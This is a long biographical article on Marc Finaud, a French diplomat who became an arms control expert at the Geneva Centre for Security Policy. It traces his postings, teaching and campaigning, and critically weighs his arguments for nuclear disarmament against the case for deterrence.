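# Marc Finaud: from French diplomat to arms control expert at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy

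## Diplomatic career, 1977 to 2004

Marc Finaud (born 1953) is a former French diplomat who became an arms control specialist and a campaigner against nuclear weapons. He served in the French diplomatic service from 1977 to 2013, with postings in the Soviet Union, Poland, Israel and Australia and about four years on the French delegation to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. From 2004 to 2022 he worked at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), an international foundation that trains officials and officers in security policy, at first on secondment from the foreign ministry. The career dates come from GCSP's staff profile, *Mr Marc Finaud*, and the year of birth comes from *Marc Finaud*, an author note in the journal Cadmus, which published one of his papers.

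Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, transfer or use of weapons. It does not have to eliminate any; two states that cap their missile forces at equal levels are practising arms control. Disarmament is the reduction or elimination of a class of weapons, as when a state destroys its stock of chemical shells. Non-proliferation covers measures that stop weapons spreading to states or groups that lack them, such as export controls and inspections of civilian nuclear plants. Governments with nuclear weapons tend to favour non-proliferation much more than disarmament, and this preference causes much of the argument among diplomats in the field.

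The Conference on Disarmament is the standing forum in Geneva where states negotiate disarmament treaties. It took its present name in 1984 and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. It now has 65 members, and the delegation list of the Conference on Disarmament (1993) covers 37. The Conference reports each year to the United Nations General Assembly, whose First Committee deals with disarmament in New York. The First Committee votes, so it reaches results faster, but its resolutions are recommendations.

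Most of the evidence for Finaud's career before 2004 comes from biographical notes on the websites of institutions that employed or published him. People usually supply the facts for such notes themselves, so the notes are fairly good evidence of the posts he held. They are poor evidence of his influence, because job titles don't show who drafted a proposal or changed a minister's mind.

### Leningrad, Paris and Warsaw, 1977 to 1989

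Finaud has a master's degree in international law from Aix-en-Provence and is a graduate of the Paris Institute of Political Studies, according to *Marc Finaud*, a speaker's page from Guatemala's Universidad Francisco Marroquín. The fullest account of his career is the European Leadership Network's *Marc Finaud*, a note by a London-based group of former officials and security experts. According to the note, he started in the ministry's Military Cooperation Division in 1977 and moved to Leningrad, now St Petersburg, as vice-consul the same year.

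The Leningrad dates do not quite agree. The European Leadership Network's note ends the posting in 1978, but GCSP's *Marc Finaud's Publications* includes a 2012 article called "The Non-Conformist Painters of Leningrad and the French Consulate-General 1977-1979". He may have left early in 1979, the year his next job began, or the dates in the title may refer to the consulate's dealings with the painters rather than his own stay. The article is more useful as a hint about the work, because it connects the consulate with artists outside the officially approved Soviet art world.

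From 1979 to 1982 Finaud worked in Paris, in the ministry's Directorate for Europe, on the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). These East-West talks had produced the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states accepted principles on borders and human rights and agreed to give notice of large military manoeuvres. It was his first job that clearly involved arms control. France had proposed a European disarmament conference in 1978 and pressed for it at the CSCE meeting that opened in Madrid in 1980. GCSP counts the CSCE among Finaud's "multilateral missions", whereas the European Leadership Network places the job in a Paris directorate. Both could be right if he travelled with the French delegation, but neither organisation says he did.

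In 1982 and 1983 he was chief of staff to the ministry's secretary-general, its most senior career official. EFSAS, a foundation for South Asian studies, mentioned the same title when introducing Finaud as a speaker at an event alongside the 40th session of the UN Human Rights Council. This is weak confirmation, as both notes may well draw on the same curriculum vitae.

He then went to the embassy in Warsaw as first secretary. The European Leadership Network's note on him gives no dates for Warsaw, and his next dated post begins in 1989. That leaves about six years for a kind of posting that often lasts three or four, so Finaud may have had a long stay in Poland, or the note may omit a job. GCSP's list of his publications starts in 1993, too late to show which.

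### The French delegation in Geneva, 1989 to 1993

Finaud's years in Geneva matter most for his later work, and they are the part of his diplomatic career documented by more than biographical notes. According to the European Leadership Network, he was second counsellor on the French delegation to the Conference on Disarmament from 1989 to 1993, dealing with nuclear and outer space issues and with conventional and biological weapons. He also served on the French delegation to the First Committee in New York.

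UN documents confirm the rank and some of the dates. The Conference on Disarmament's delegation list of 30 January 1991 gives Finaud's title as "Deuxième Conseiller" and places him fourth of eight French names, after Ambassador Pierre Morel, the deputy Bertrand Besancenot and a scientific counsellor, Pierre Canonne. On 8 June 1993 he had the same title and was listed third, behind a new ambassador, Gérard Errera, and Besancenot. He was a mid-ranking diplomat in a small delegation, and fairly senior within it by 1993.

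The main negotiation in Geneva at the time was on chemical weapons, and France had a large part in it. In January 1989 Paris hosted an international conference to reaffirm the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans their use. In January 1993 governments returned to Paris to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose text the Conference on Disarmament had completed the previous September. The convention also bans the production and possession of chemical weapons and provides for inspections. Finaud's biography does not list chemical weapons among his files, so there is no good reason to credit him, rather than his delegation, with the Conference's main achievement of those years.

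The Conference discussed several nuclear issues at length, but these discussions had produced no treaty by 1993. The subject index to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport de la Conférence du désarmement* (1991) lists a nuclear test ban immediately after procedure and membership, followed by the nuclear arms race and nuclear disarmament. In 1992 a special committee also worked on security assurances, which are promises by nuclear-armed states not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them. Finaud returned to that subject in a 2017 publication. In August 1993 members agreed to negotiate a comprehensive test ban, and the talks began in January 1994, by which time Finaud was working in Paris.

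A committee also met each year to discuss how to prevent an arms race in outer space, without result. The main European talks on conventional weapons took place in Vienna, while discussions of these weapons in New York and Geneva were largely about transparency. In December 1991 the General Assembly created a register to which governments report their imports and exports of tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons, and the Conference took up transparency the following year.

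Diplomacy on biological weapons was more active. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits their development, production and stockpiling but has no inspection system. Its third review conference met in Geneva from 9 to 27 September 1991. The conference's *Final Document* (1992) has an annex on confidence-building measures, under which states exchange information about matters such as their research laboratories. Verification was a harder problem. In a newsletter published before the meeting by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva, Bas ter Haar drew attention to the conceptual difficulty of verifying the convention. Much of the equipment that can grow a biological weapon can also make a vaccine. The conference nevertheless set up a group of experts to study possible verification methods.

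France gave that group a twelve-page paper with tables, *Group of Experts on the verification of the Biological Weapons Convention*, dated 30 March 1992. Finaud was posted to Geneva to work on this subject at the time, so he may have worked on the paper, but the catalogue entry lists France as the only author. Diplomatic papers are nearly always anonymous in this way, which is the main reason his share in French proposals is so hard to establish.

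Speeches are no better a guide, because the ambassador usually gave them. Errera (1991) addressed the First Committee for France on 30 October 1991, in a debate that included nuclear testing, and also spoke for France at the Conference on Disarmament in 1992, according to its records. A second counsellor typically drafts such speeches, reports home and negotiates wording with other delegations. This skilled work may shape a text considerably, but the counsellor's name rarely appears on it.

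French policy changed during the posting. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a device before 1967. The other parties agree not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. France was one of the five but refused to sign. Its governments objected that the treaty entrenched American and Soviet dominance, but promised to act as though France had joined. France had taken a similar approach to the Biological Weapons Convention. A French Senate report from 1983-84 describes how it stayed out of the convention but imposed comparable obligations on itself through a law of June 1972.

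President François Mitterrand announced in June 1991 that France would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The government suspended nuclear tests in April 1992, and France acceded to the treaty in August. Accession turned a unilateral promise into a legal obligation, which included the duty to negotiate on disarmament. Finaud handled nuclear issues in Geneva during this period, and other delegations probably heard the new position from him, among others. The decision was the president's, however, and the biographical notes do not connect Finaud with it. The French delegation list for June 1993 includes a seismologist from the Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Massinon, while the list for January 1991 includes none. States use seismology to detect underground tests, so the addition would be consistent with the government starting to take a test ban seriously, although two lists are too few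 to prove it.

Finaud later publicly criticized French nuclear policy, but his writings from the early 1990s give only a faint clue to whether he already had doubts. In 1993, while a serving diplomat, he published "Disarmament and Other Aphorisms" in the *International Geneva Yearbook*, and in 1994 a sequel, "More Disarmament and Other Aphorisms or A Brave New World Order". The second title combines the name of Aldous Huxley's dystopian novel with the "new world order" that President George H. W. Bush had proclaimed after the Cold War. Writing aphorisms about his own trade shows some ironic distance from it, but the titles are not enough to show that he opposed the French deterrent.

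### The ministry's information department, 1993 to 1996

Finaud was still on the Geneva delegation list in June 1993, so he probably moved to Paris that summer or later. The European Leadership Network describes his new post as head of the Information Department and alternate spokesman. Universidad Francisco Marroquín calls it "Head of Public Affairs", which looks like a looser translation of the same job title.

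"France on the Net", published in March 1996 in *Label France*, a quarterly that the ministry produced in nine languages, fits the post closely. The article was part of presenting France abroad at a time when foreign ministries were just discovering the internet, and it is weak evidence of an independent interest in technology. Finaud kept up his earlier specialism by lecturing on arms control and disarmament in a postgraduate course at Marne-la-Vallée University in 1995 and 1996, the first teaching in his biography.

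This was an awkward time for a French spokesman with that background. President Jacques Chirac resumed nuclear testing in the Pacific in September 1995 and ended it in January 1996, after six explosions and widespread protest. The foreign ministry was partly responsible for defending the tests abroad. The biographical notes do not cover what Finaud did or said about the tests.

### Tel Aviv and the 1996 ceasefire understanding

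In 1996 Finaud became deputy head of mission at the French embassy in Tel Aviv, and he stayed until the end of 2000 or the first days of 2001. During the posting he also joined the negotiating team of the European Union's special envoy to the Middle East. In his later writing on the region, he discusses an agreement from 1996.

In April 1996 Israel bombarded Lebanon from the air and sea in "Grapes of Wrath", an operation against the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah. Israeli fire hit a UN compound at Qana where many civilians had taken shelter. In the ceasefire understanding of 26 April, the two sides agreed not to attack civilians across the border or use civilian villages as launching sites. The understanding did not try to end the conflict, and soldiers and fighters could still attack each other in the strip of southern Lebanon that Israel occupied.

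A monitoring group made up of the United States, France, Syria, Israel and Lebanon examined complaints from governments that believed the other side had broken the rules. It had no means of enforcement, but it was useful because it brought Israeli, Lebanese and Syrian representatives together to discuss incidents, with two outside powers present, before the next reprisal.

Many accounts credit American diplomacy for the ceasefire, but the summary of a book by Charette (2018), France's foreign minister at the time, credits French mediation and the minister himself. Finaud's sympathy for the French account is clear enough from the title of his article in *Revue Défense Nationale* on the twentieth anniversary of the April 1996 events, which recalls a time "when France was active in the Near East".

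A year before that article, in *The 1996 “Grapes of Wrath” Ceasefire Agreement and the Israel-Lebanon Monitoring Group*, Finaud (2015) had called the arrangement "a model of successful negotiations in conflict management". Researchers at American University, writing in 2026, find that each Israeli-Lebanese agreement brought only a temporary pause or a marginal reduction in violence. They praise only the 1949 armistice, which helped to prevent full-scale war for roughly two decades. The disagreement is partly about the standard for success. "Conflict management" is a modest aim, and an arrangement that spares some civilians while a war continues can meet it. But if the reduction in violence was only marginal, "model" is too strong a word even by that standard.

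The understanding still appeals to some of those involved. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Hezbollah hoped in April 2026 that talks in Islamabad would lead to a similar arrangement, with fighting confined to the areas that Israel occupied. An armed movement may value such terms because they leave it free to fight.

None of the biographical notes credits Finaud with helping to negotiate the understanding or with a seat on the monitoring group. The month of his move to Tel Aviv is unclear, and he may still have been in the ministry's press operation in Paris when the fighting stopped. His work for the European envoy began after the negotiations, since the EU appointed its first envoy, Miguel Ángel Moratinos, only in November 1996. As deputy head of mission, he was well placed to follow the monitoring group, of which France was one of five members. His later account is therefore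 valuable as the view of an informed observer who had also represented one of the mediating governments.

### Sydney, 2001 to 2004

In January 2001 Finaud moved to Sydney as consul-general. The biographical notes give no end date for the posting, but his secondment to the GCSP began in 2004.

In July 2003 the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* published "The Israeli-Palestinian Conflict: Is There a Way Out?" under the name Marek Arnaud, a pseudonym that GCSP's list of publications attributes to Finaud. He had published his disarmament essays in the 1990s under his own name. In 2003 he was still a serving French official, recently back from Israel, and presumably thought it riskier to write openly about this conflict than about disarmament.

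## Teaching and research posts in Geneva since 2004

In 2004 the French foreign ministry lent Finaud to the GCSP, and he has had some connection with it ever since. The 1985 Geneva summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev convinced the Swiss government that it needed more expertise in disarmament, so it started the course that became the GCSP, a nine-month programme for Swiss and foreign officials. In 1995 Adolf Ogi, the defence minister, turned the course into an international foundation with 11 member states, including France. A year later Switzerland, though neutral, joined the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme for cooperation with non-members, and offered the centre as part of its contribution. This account comes from the GCSP's 2023 annual report.

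The Swiss government still supports the foundation, and 55 states and the Canton of Geneva govern it, according to the GCSP's 2025 catalogue. In 2023 it had 1,330 course participants of 117 nationalities. Most of its students are mid-career diplomats, military officers, other civil servants, and staff of international organisations, charities and companies.

An official on secondment remains a member of the home service while working for someone else. Secondment was natural at the GCSP, whose first director, Daniel Woker, had recruited experts from the main member countries to teach the earliest courses. Finaud's profiles do not give the terms of his secondment, such as who paid his salary or whether the French government checked what he published. His publications suggest that he had a fair amount of freedom. In April 2013, when he was probably still a French official, he co-edited a journal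 issue called "Moving Beyond Nuclear Deterrence" under his own name, although deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, was and is the basis of French defence. The one exception is a 2006 book, *The Weak Send Rocks, The Strong Send Rockets*, for which he again used the name Marek Arnaud.

Finaud arrived while the centre was changing its curriculum. Gérard Stoudmann, the director from 2002 to 2006, added subjects such as critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 2001, and began working with Nayef Al-Rodhan, a scholar of globalisation. The GCSP's list of Finaud's publications includes a 2006 piece on information technology and terrorism for its globalisation programme and a 2008 book on biosecurity, written with Al-Rodhan and two others. His move into new technologies therefore partly reflected his employer's priorities. In more routine work,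 he and Annawitt were rapporteurs for workshops on the illicit trade in weapons and materials, and wrote up the participants' discussions in *Reinforcing Disarmament* (Annawitt and Finaud, 2011).

### Titles after 2013

Finaud left the diplomatic service in 2013, and the GCSP then employed him until 2022, according to his GCSP profile. His titles in these years seem inconsistent mainly because they come from different dates. The author note to a November 2013 article in Cadmus lists him as Senior Advisor in the Emerging Security Challenges Programme. The note probably dates from about then, since it also describes his secondment as over. EFSAS introduced him in March 2019 as Senior Programme Advisor, which may be the same job without the programme's name.

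By 28 August 2020, Finaud was Head of Arms Proliferation, according to a GCSP notice for a piece he wrote on nuclear testing. His title had changed at some point in the previous seventeen months, which may have been a promotion or only a new name for work he already did. He still held the title in June 2021, when he contributed to *Biden-Putin Geneva Summit*, a set of expert commentaries from GCSP.

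From August 2013 to May 2015, while still working for the GCSP, he was a senior resident fellow in UNIDIR's programme on weapons of mass destruction. On 17 September 2013 the GCSP published his editorial on Syria's chemical disarmament, and UNIDIR issued a paper that he appears to have written.

### The UNIDIR paper of 2013

UNIDIR's *The United Nations General Assembly High-Level Meeting on Nuclear Disarmament* (2013) was a briefing for a one-day meeting due on 26 September, and it lists only the institute as author. Finaud's publication list includes a UNIDIR background paper with a different title, which matches that of a UNIDIR event in New York on the day of the meeting, *How Can the High-Level Meeting Contribute to Progress in Nuclear Disarmament?* (2013). He probably listed the briefing under the event's name, since it addresses the same question and he had joined the institute the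 month before.

Cuba had initiated the resolution calling the meeting, on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. The General Assembly adopted it by 179 votes to none, with France, Britain, Israel and the United States abstaining. The French delegation questioned the value of another meeting, saying that suitable forums already existed, including the Conference on Disarmament. UNIDIR reported this objection but pointed out that the Conference had produced nothing of substance since 1996.

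The most useful part of the paper is a set of benchmarks for judging whether nuclear-armed states are making progress. The first is the number of warheads and delivery vehicles they dismantle, rather than agreements that only provide a framework for reductions. They could also negotiate with states that have no nuclear weapons, as governments had done over chemical weapons and landmines. Until they eliminate their weapons, they could reduce alert levels, publish more about their arsenals and declare that the weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. Such declarations are hard to verify and easy to reverse, as the paper acknowledges in the case of alert levels.

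If Finaud wrote the paper, he thought disarmament required more than goodwill. The paper rejects giving disarmament priority over non-proliferation, and accepts that American and Russian cuts depend on settling disputes about missile defence. It links the arsenals of Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea to unresolved regional conflicts, and recommends parallel talks on peace and denuclearisation. Its argument about public opinion is weaker. According to the paper, it should be "relatively easy" to convince people in most countries that nuclear weapons cannot deter the main threats, such as climate change and terrorism. Many voters could accept that and still want a deterrent against Russia or China.

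The news agency IPS reported in *Banning Nukes Still a Political Fantasy* (2013) that the meeting produced no concrete assurances from the five recognised nuclear powers. UNIDIR had not expected detailed dialogue in a single day and had hoped mainly for more political attention. The paper also called for regular follow-up meetings, and the General Assembly did start to mark 26 September each year as a day for the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

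### Courses and the arms proliferation cluster

At the GCSP, Finaud's main job was teaching. The centre began organising its work into thematic clusters after a change of leadership in 2014, and arms proliferation was one of them. In a May 2021 GCSP podcast, *Weapons negotiations in the midst of global conflict*, the host listed the four courses Finaud was leading that year. Two were on arms control for officials from the Middle East and North Africa, and two were on implementing the Arms Trade Treaty, which has set conditions for international transfers of conventional weapons since 2014. A government that joins the treaty has to run a system of export controls, assess whether the weapons it sells could be used in serious abuses, and report on its trade every year. The treaty courses had a practical purpose because small ministries often lack people who know how to do this.

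The team is now the Arms Control and Disarmament Cluster, and the GCSP still offers training on both subjects, as well as on the Biological Weapons Convention. The cluster is headed by Simon Cleobury, who was Britain's deputy disarmament ambassador in Geneva until 2023, according to GCSP's *Mr Simon Cleobury*. Like Finaud, he represented a nuclear-armed state at the Conference on Disarmament earlier in his career. His first listed publication for the centre dates from July 2023, so he probably started at least several months after Finaud left, and someone else may have run the cluster in between.

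Finaud also taught negotiation. In October 2018 he gave a two-day workshop for diplomats and officials at UNITAR, the UN's training institute, titled *Training Workshop on Conference Diplomacy and Multilateral Negotiation* (2018). He compiled an English-French glossary of more than 10,000 international security acronyms for students.

Finaud explained arms control in two GCSP podcasts. In *Towards an Evidence-Based Arms Control and Disarmament*, he went through the main treaties for a general audience. In the May 2021 episode, he sorted negotiations into bilateral, regional and multilateral ones, then discussed weapons that no treaty yet covered. He was clear and quick but sometimes oversimplified. For example, he told listeners that the test-ban treaty was the last agreement the Conference on Disarmament adopted. The Conference negotiated the text, but India blocked consensus in 1996 and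 the General Assembly adopted it instead.

Finaud also argued that states conclude most arms control agreements in times of high tension, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, the year of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. But the treaty opened for signature on 1 July, before Soviet-led forces invaded in August. The invasion delayed American ratification and the start of talks on strategic weapons. His other example, the Vietnam War, fits the argument better, since Washington and Moscow finished the treaty during that war.

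It is much harder to find out what the training achieved. The GCSP publishes totals, such as 99 courses and other educational activities in 2023 and more than 11,000 alumni. It says its alumni shape the policies of governments around the world, but does not support this with results for particular courses or teachers. Its ISO 9001 certificate covers quality management, not what former students go on to do. One could compare the treaty reports of governments that sent officials to Finaud's courses with those of governments that did not, although keener governments were presumably more likely to send someone.

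### A classroom deal with North Korea

Finaud's best-documented teaching exercise took place at the University of Geneva rather than the GCSP. He and Micheline Calmy-Rey, a former Swiss president and foreign minister, described it in *The North Korea Nuclear Deal: Our Students Did It*, which the Honolulu-based institute Pacific Forum published in September 2019.

Calmy-Rey ran a master's seminar on negotiation that ended each year with a simulation. In autumn 2018 the subject was the Korean Peninsula. Most of the students came from Geneva, and others from the Swiss technical university ETH Zurich and MGIMO, the Moscow institute that trains Russian diplomats. The organisers mixed nationalities within each delegation so that students did not simply speak for their own countries. The students had two full days to negotiate, with help from experts. To save time, two retired diplomats chaired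 the negotiations, one from Switzerland and one from the UN. Finaud fits neither description, so he was more likely one of the experts.

The programme for the following year, the University of Geneva's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (2019), describes the preparation more fully. That year's subject was the war in eastern Ukraine. Over about two months, students heard from specialists and officials, with sessions on Russian, Ukrainian and EU views. They drew lots for their teams, negotiated for two days in December, then attended a debriefing and handed in reports and press releases. The seminar has continued, and its subject in the University of Geneva's *Art and Science of Negotiations* (2025) is the military use of artificial intelligence.

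Calmy-Rey taught diplomatic engineering, a method the Swiss foreign ministry helped to develop. It combines technical and mathematical tools with ideas from the Harvard approach of Roger Fisher and William Ury, who advised negotiators to look for the interests behind stated positions. Negotiators break a dispute into problems small enough to solve and look for trades that leave both sides better off. On North Korea, they might match the closure of a particular plant with relief from a particular sanction, then agree which comes first. The students outlined a deal along these general lines, with mutual concessions and a plan for when and how to carry them out.

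The real negotiations went worse than the simulation a few months earlier. In February 2019, Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Hanoi and left without an agreement. Costello (2025), a fellow at the Quincy Institute in Washington, believes that North Korea offered to stop producing nuclear weapons in return for relief from civilian sanctions, and that the talks failed partly because of hard-liners such as John Bolton and Mike Pompeo. If so, an acceptable bargain may well have existed, but members of the American delegation obstructed it, which students in a seminar have no reason to do to their own side.

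Suh (2019), in *From Singapore to Hanoi and Beyond*, attributed the failure to the two governments' incompatible ideas of the peninsula's future. This is a more serious problem for the classroom result, because even a clever sequence of concessions cannot settle a disagreement about where the sequence should end.

The students also had good reasons to agree. They had a deadline and helpful chairs, and would not have to live with the consequences. In a similar exercise from Hong Kong, Fung (2018), in *Negotiating the Nuclear and Humanitarian Crisis on the Korean Peninsula*, gave students the task of reaching consensus and presented the simulation as a way to teach the trade-offs. A classroom agreement can usefully show that a set of concessions fits together on paper, and it may turn up ideas that officials have missed. It is very weak evidence that governments would accept the terms or keep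 to them. Several groups working separately would have made a better test, especially if they had all got stuck at the same point. "Our Students Did It" therefore overstates the result, although the abstract describes only "the contours of a possible deal".

### Affiliations since 2022

Finaud gave up his staff job in 2022 but is still a Senior Advisor and Associate Fellow in the GCSP's Global Fellowship Initiative, which gives outside experts a base at the centre. He has also become a Swiss citizen. The European Leadership Network lists him as vice-president of Initiatives pour le désarmement nucléaire (IDN), a French association that campaigns for nuclear disarmament. He was writing for IDN by February 2018, but it is not clear when he became vice-president. His link with the European Leadership Network goes back at least to December 2012, when it published his article on the Middle East.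 In November 2024 he contributed to its "Network Reflections" series, which suggests that he was a member by then.

Neither organisation dates its profile of him. The latest entry in the GCSP's list of his publications and interviews is from March 2025, so he probably still held all these positions in late 2026. The GCSP promises impartiality, while IDN campaigns against a policy of France, one of the GCSP's founding members. The centre's disclaimer that its experts speak only for themselves therefore matters in his case.

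## The case for nuclear disarmament in essays and campaigns

Finaud has argued for abolishing nuclear weapons in lectures, articles and short books, mostly for GCSP and IDN. His three main claims are that no evidence shows deterrence kept the peace, that the risk of nuclear use is high, and that no government could use the weapons without breaking the laws of war. These texts do not show whether he persuaded any government. France, which he once served as a diplomat, has moved further from his position. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced that the country would increase its number of warheads.

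### Deterrence and peace since 1945

On 4 March 2024, *Le Monde* published an article under a title stating that there is no scientific basis for the claim that nuclear deterrence has ensured peace. According to GCSP's list of his publications, Finaud signed it with the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, the physicist Annick Suzor-Weiner and General Bernard Norlain, a former air force commander and now president of IDN.

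Finaud set out his reasoning in a talk in Basel, *What Nuclear-Weapon Possessor States Tell Us and What We should Reply* (2019). Nuclear-armed states say their weapons have prevented a major war between them since 1945. Finaud replied that the absence of such a war might have other causes, and that nobody can prove why something did not happen. He also listed wars that deterrence had failed to prevent. Arab states attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and India and Pakistan fought in 1999, when both had nuclear weapons.

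Defenders of deterrence can answer that they would expect small wars, a pattern scholars call the stability-instability paradox. According to EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, two nuclear-armed states become much less likely to fight a war for survival but more likely to fight minor or indirect ones. Argentina did not threaten Britain's survival, and in 1973 Egypt and Syria were mainly trying to recover land that Israel had occupied. France reserves its nuclear weapons for threats to its "vital interests", so a French strategist would not expect them to prevent a war over distant islands.

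The paradox is hard to test because it is consistent with both peace and small wars. Finaud is therefore right that the record doesn't prove that deterrence kept the peace, but it doesn't prove the opposite either. He and the defenders of deterrence disagree over who has the burden of proof. In a lecture at the Geneva Academy, *Can the Humanitarian Paradigm Be Applied to Nuclear Weapons?* (2018), he said that people do not rely on "proof by absence" where there is real risk, so they should not do so with millions of lives at stake. A defender could say the same about disarmament, which would be a huge gamble if the weapons have prevented a third world war. In January 2018, Macron called the debates about deterrence legitimate but settled (quoted in Kempf, *Le nucléaire militaire français dans un nouveau contexte stratégique*, 2018).

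Finaud's argument about Japan is weaker. He told the Basel audience that historians had shown with "undisputable evidence" that Japan surrendered because the Soviet Union declared war, not because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that the whole foundation of deterrence was therefore flawed. His only reference was a book by the American writer Ward Wilson. The 2018 lecture also takes its history largely from Wilson's 2013 talk to the Carnegie Council, *Five Myths About Nuclear Weapons*. Historians still argue about how much each event mattered, because the two bombs and the Soviet declaration all came within four days. Even if Finaud is right about Japan, his conclusion about deterrence does not follow, since a bomb might fail to make a losing country surrender and still deter another country from starting a war.

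Finaud also said in Basel that nuclear-armed states had invaded Ukraine, Iraq and Libya after those countries' nuclear programmes ended, so it was no wonder that North Korea hesitated to disarm. He was arguing that praising nuclear weapons encourages other states to want them. But his example also supports the case for deterrence, because if North Korea has good reason to think that a bomb keeps invaders away, deterrence works at least some of the time.

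### The risk of nuclear use

In the 2018 lecture, Finaud argued that governments had lowered the threshold for nuclear use. He said that some 1,900 weapons could be launched within 15 minutes, and that military doctrines allowed a nuclear response to conventional, chemical or even cyber attacks. New warheads had smaller yields, which might make leaders readier to use them, and new missiles were harder to detect. He also cited the risk of accidents, terrorism and hacking. He concluded that doctrine and technology were making nuclear use "more likely if not inevitable".

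Defenders see some of these changes as improvements. An enemy may not believe a threat to destroy whole cities in response to a limited attack. Defenders argue that a smaller warhead makes the threat more believable and so makes an attack less likely. They can also point out that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while armies have continued to use chemical and conventional weapons. Finaud reported this last argument fairly in the lecture.

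Finaud's best example is France's option of launching a single nuclear strike as a "warning", to show an aggressor that the conflict has changed and give deterrence a last chance. In his response to Macron's speech, Finaud (2026) called this a plan to start a nuclear war. He doubted that a nuclear-armed enemy would leave such a strike unanswered, especially as the French air-launched missile is about 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Supporters hope that the shock would make the enemy stop, but nobody can test that without fighting the war.

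Finaud's claims about risk do not fit easily with some of his claims about deterrence. To show that deterrence is unreliable, he cited former president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who revealed that he would not have used nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union had invaded France. If leaders are that reluctant, deliberate use is far from inevitable. The two claims are compatible if the main danger is error or a less cautious leader. In Basel he cited documented near-misses, and his first proposal there was to separate warheads from missiles so that nobody could launch them in haste. Defenders of deterrence worry that states would rush to reassemble the weapons in a crisis, which could look like preparation for an attack. Finaud also called for a policy of no first use, new reductions and a freeze on modernisation.

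Finaud's casualty figures are exaggerated. In a GCSP editorial, *A Treaty Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons* (2017), he equated one Russian missile with 53 Hiroshima bombs and said it could kill up to 5.3 million people, or 100,000 per bomb. In 2026 he equated the weapons aboard a French submarine with 1,000 Hiroshima bombs and doubled the deaths per bomb to 200,000, arriving at 200 million. Multiplying deaths this way is wrong because the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its explosive power, though the true number could still run to many millions.

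### Nuclear weapons and humanitarian law

Finaud argues that any use of nuclear weapons would break the rules of international humanitarian law. These rules require states at war to distinguish civilians from military targets, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and not to cause unnecessary suffering. He relies on a 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice, which found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict.

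He also cites climate studies suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from the fighting. In the 2018 lecture, he said that a war with 100 nuclear weapons could cause a famine affecting a billion people. He put the number of victims at up to two billion in the 2017 editorial and again in *Ending Nuclear Threats* (2020), an article for the magazine *Global Geneva*. If these studies are even roughly right, such a war would kill huge numbers of people in countries that had no part in it.

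The best reply comes from the same court opinion, in which the judges also said they could not decide whether nuclear use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Finaud quotes the first part of this finding in 2017, 2020 and 2026 but leaves out this part. It matters a great deal for France, which says it would use nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence.

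Defenders can also imagine a small warhead hitting a warship far from land. Finaud objects that small warheads are more usable and could not prevent escalation to a large-scale nuclear war. That is a good practical objection, but it doesn't show that the initial strike would be illegal. His legal case is very strong against attacks on or near cities but weaker as a case against all use. A rule about using weapons also doesn't settle whether a state may own them, which is why campaigners wanted a new treaty.

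### Lessons from landmines and cluster munitions

The campaign for that treaty drew on humanitarian disarmament, which restricts or bans weapons because of the harm they do to people. In *Ending Civilian Suffering*, Docherty contrasts it with earlier treaties, which put the security of states first. GCSP published Finaud's paper *Humanitarian Disarmament: Powerful New Paradigm or Naive Utopia?* in February 2017, a month before the UN talks on a nuclear ban began. In his editorial that July, Finaud cited the paper and described the ban as a result of humanitarian disarmament.

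The models were the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008. Landmines can kill or maim civilians decades after a war. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode act much like mines. Charities documented the injuries, and survivors lobbied governments. Canada and Norway then led negotiations outside the usual forums, where any major military power could have blocked them. Both treaties ban the weapons outright and require members to destroy their stocks, clear contaminated land and help victims. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, but more than 160 states joined the Mine Ban Treaty, including former producers such as France and Britain.

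Denise Garcia, a political scientist whom Finaud cites, calls such arrangements "humanitarian security regimes" and notes that they can form even when the most powerful states oppose them. Campaigners for the nuclear ban used the same methods. They stressed the effects on people, found governments willing to lead, and held a vote instead of waiting for consensus.

The comparison works less well for the weapons themselves. Mines were injuring people every week, so campaigners could show the harm as it happened. Nuclear weapons have victims too, including people exposed to fallout from tests, but the catastrophe campaigners most want to prevent has not happened. Armies could also replace mines with other weapons. Finaud thinks precise conventional weapons have made nuclear ones obsolete, but nuclear-armed governments disagree.

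The two kinds of weapon differ even more in what a state could gain by cheating. A state that hid a few thousand mines would gain little, while one that hid ten warheads could threaten all its disarmed neighbours. Even the landmine ban has lost support among governments that feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, decided to leave it in 2025. In 2018, Finaud said that it "remains to be demonstrated" whether nuclear-armed states would accept a ban.

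### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained, while the nuclear-armed states stayed away. Members may not develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow other states to station them on their territory. A nuclear-armed state can either destroy its weapons before joining, as South Africa did before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), or join and then eliminate them under an agreed timetable.

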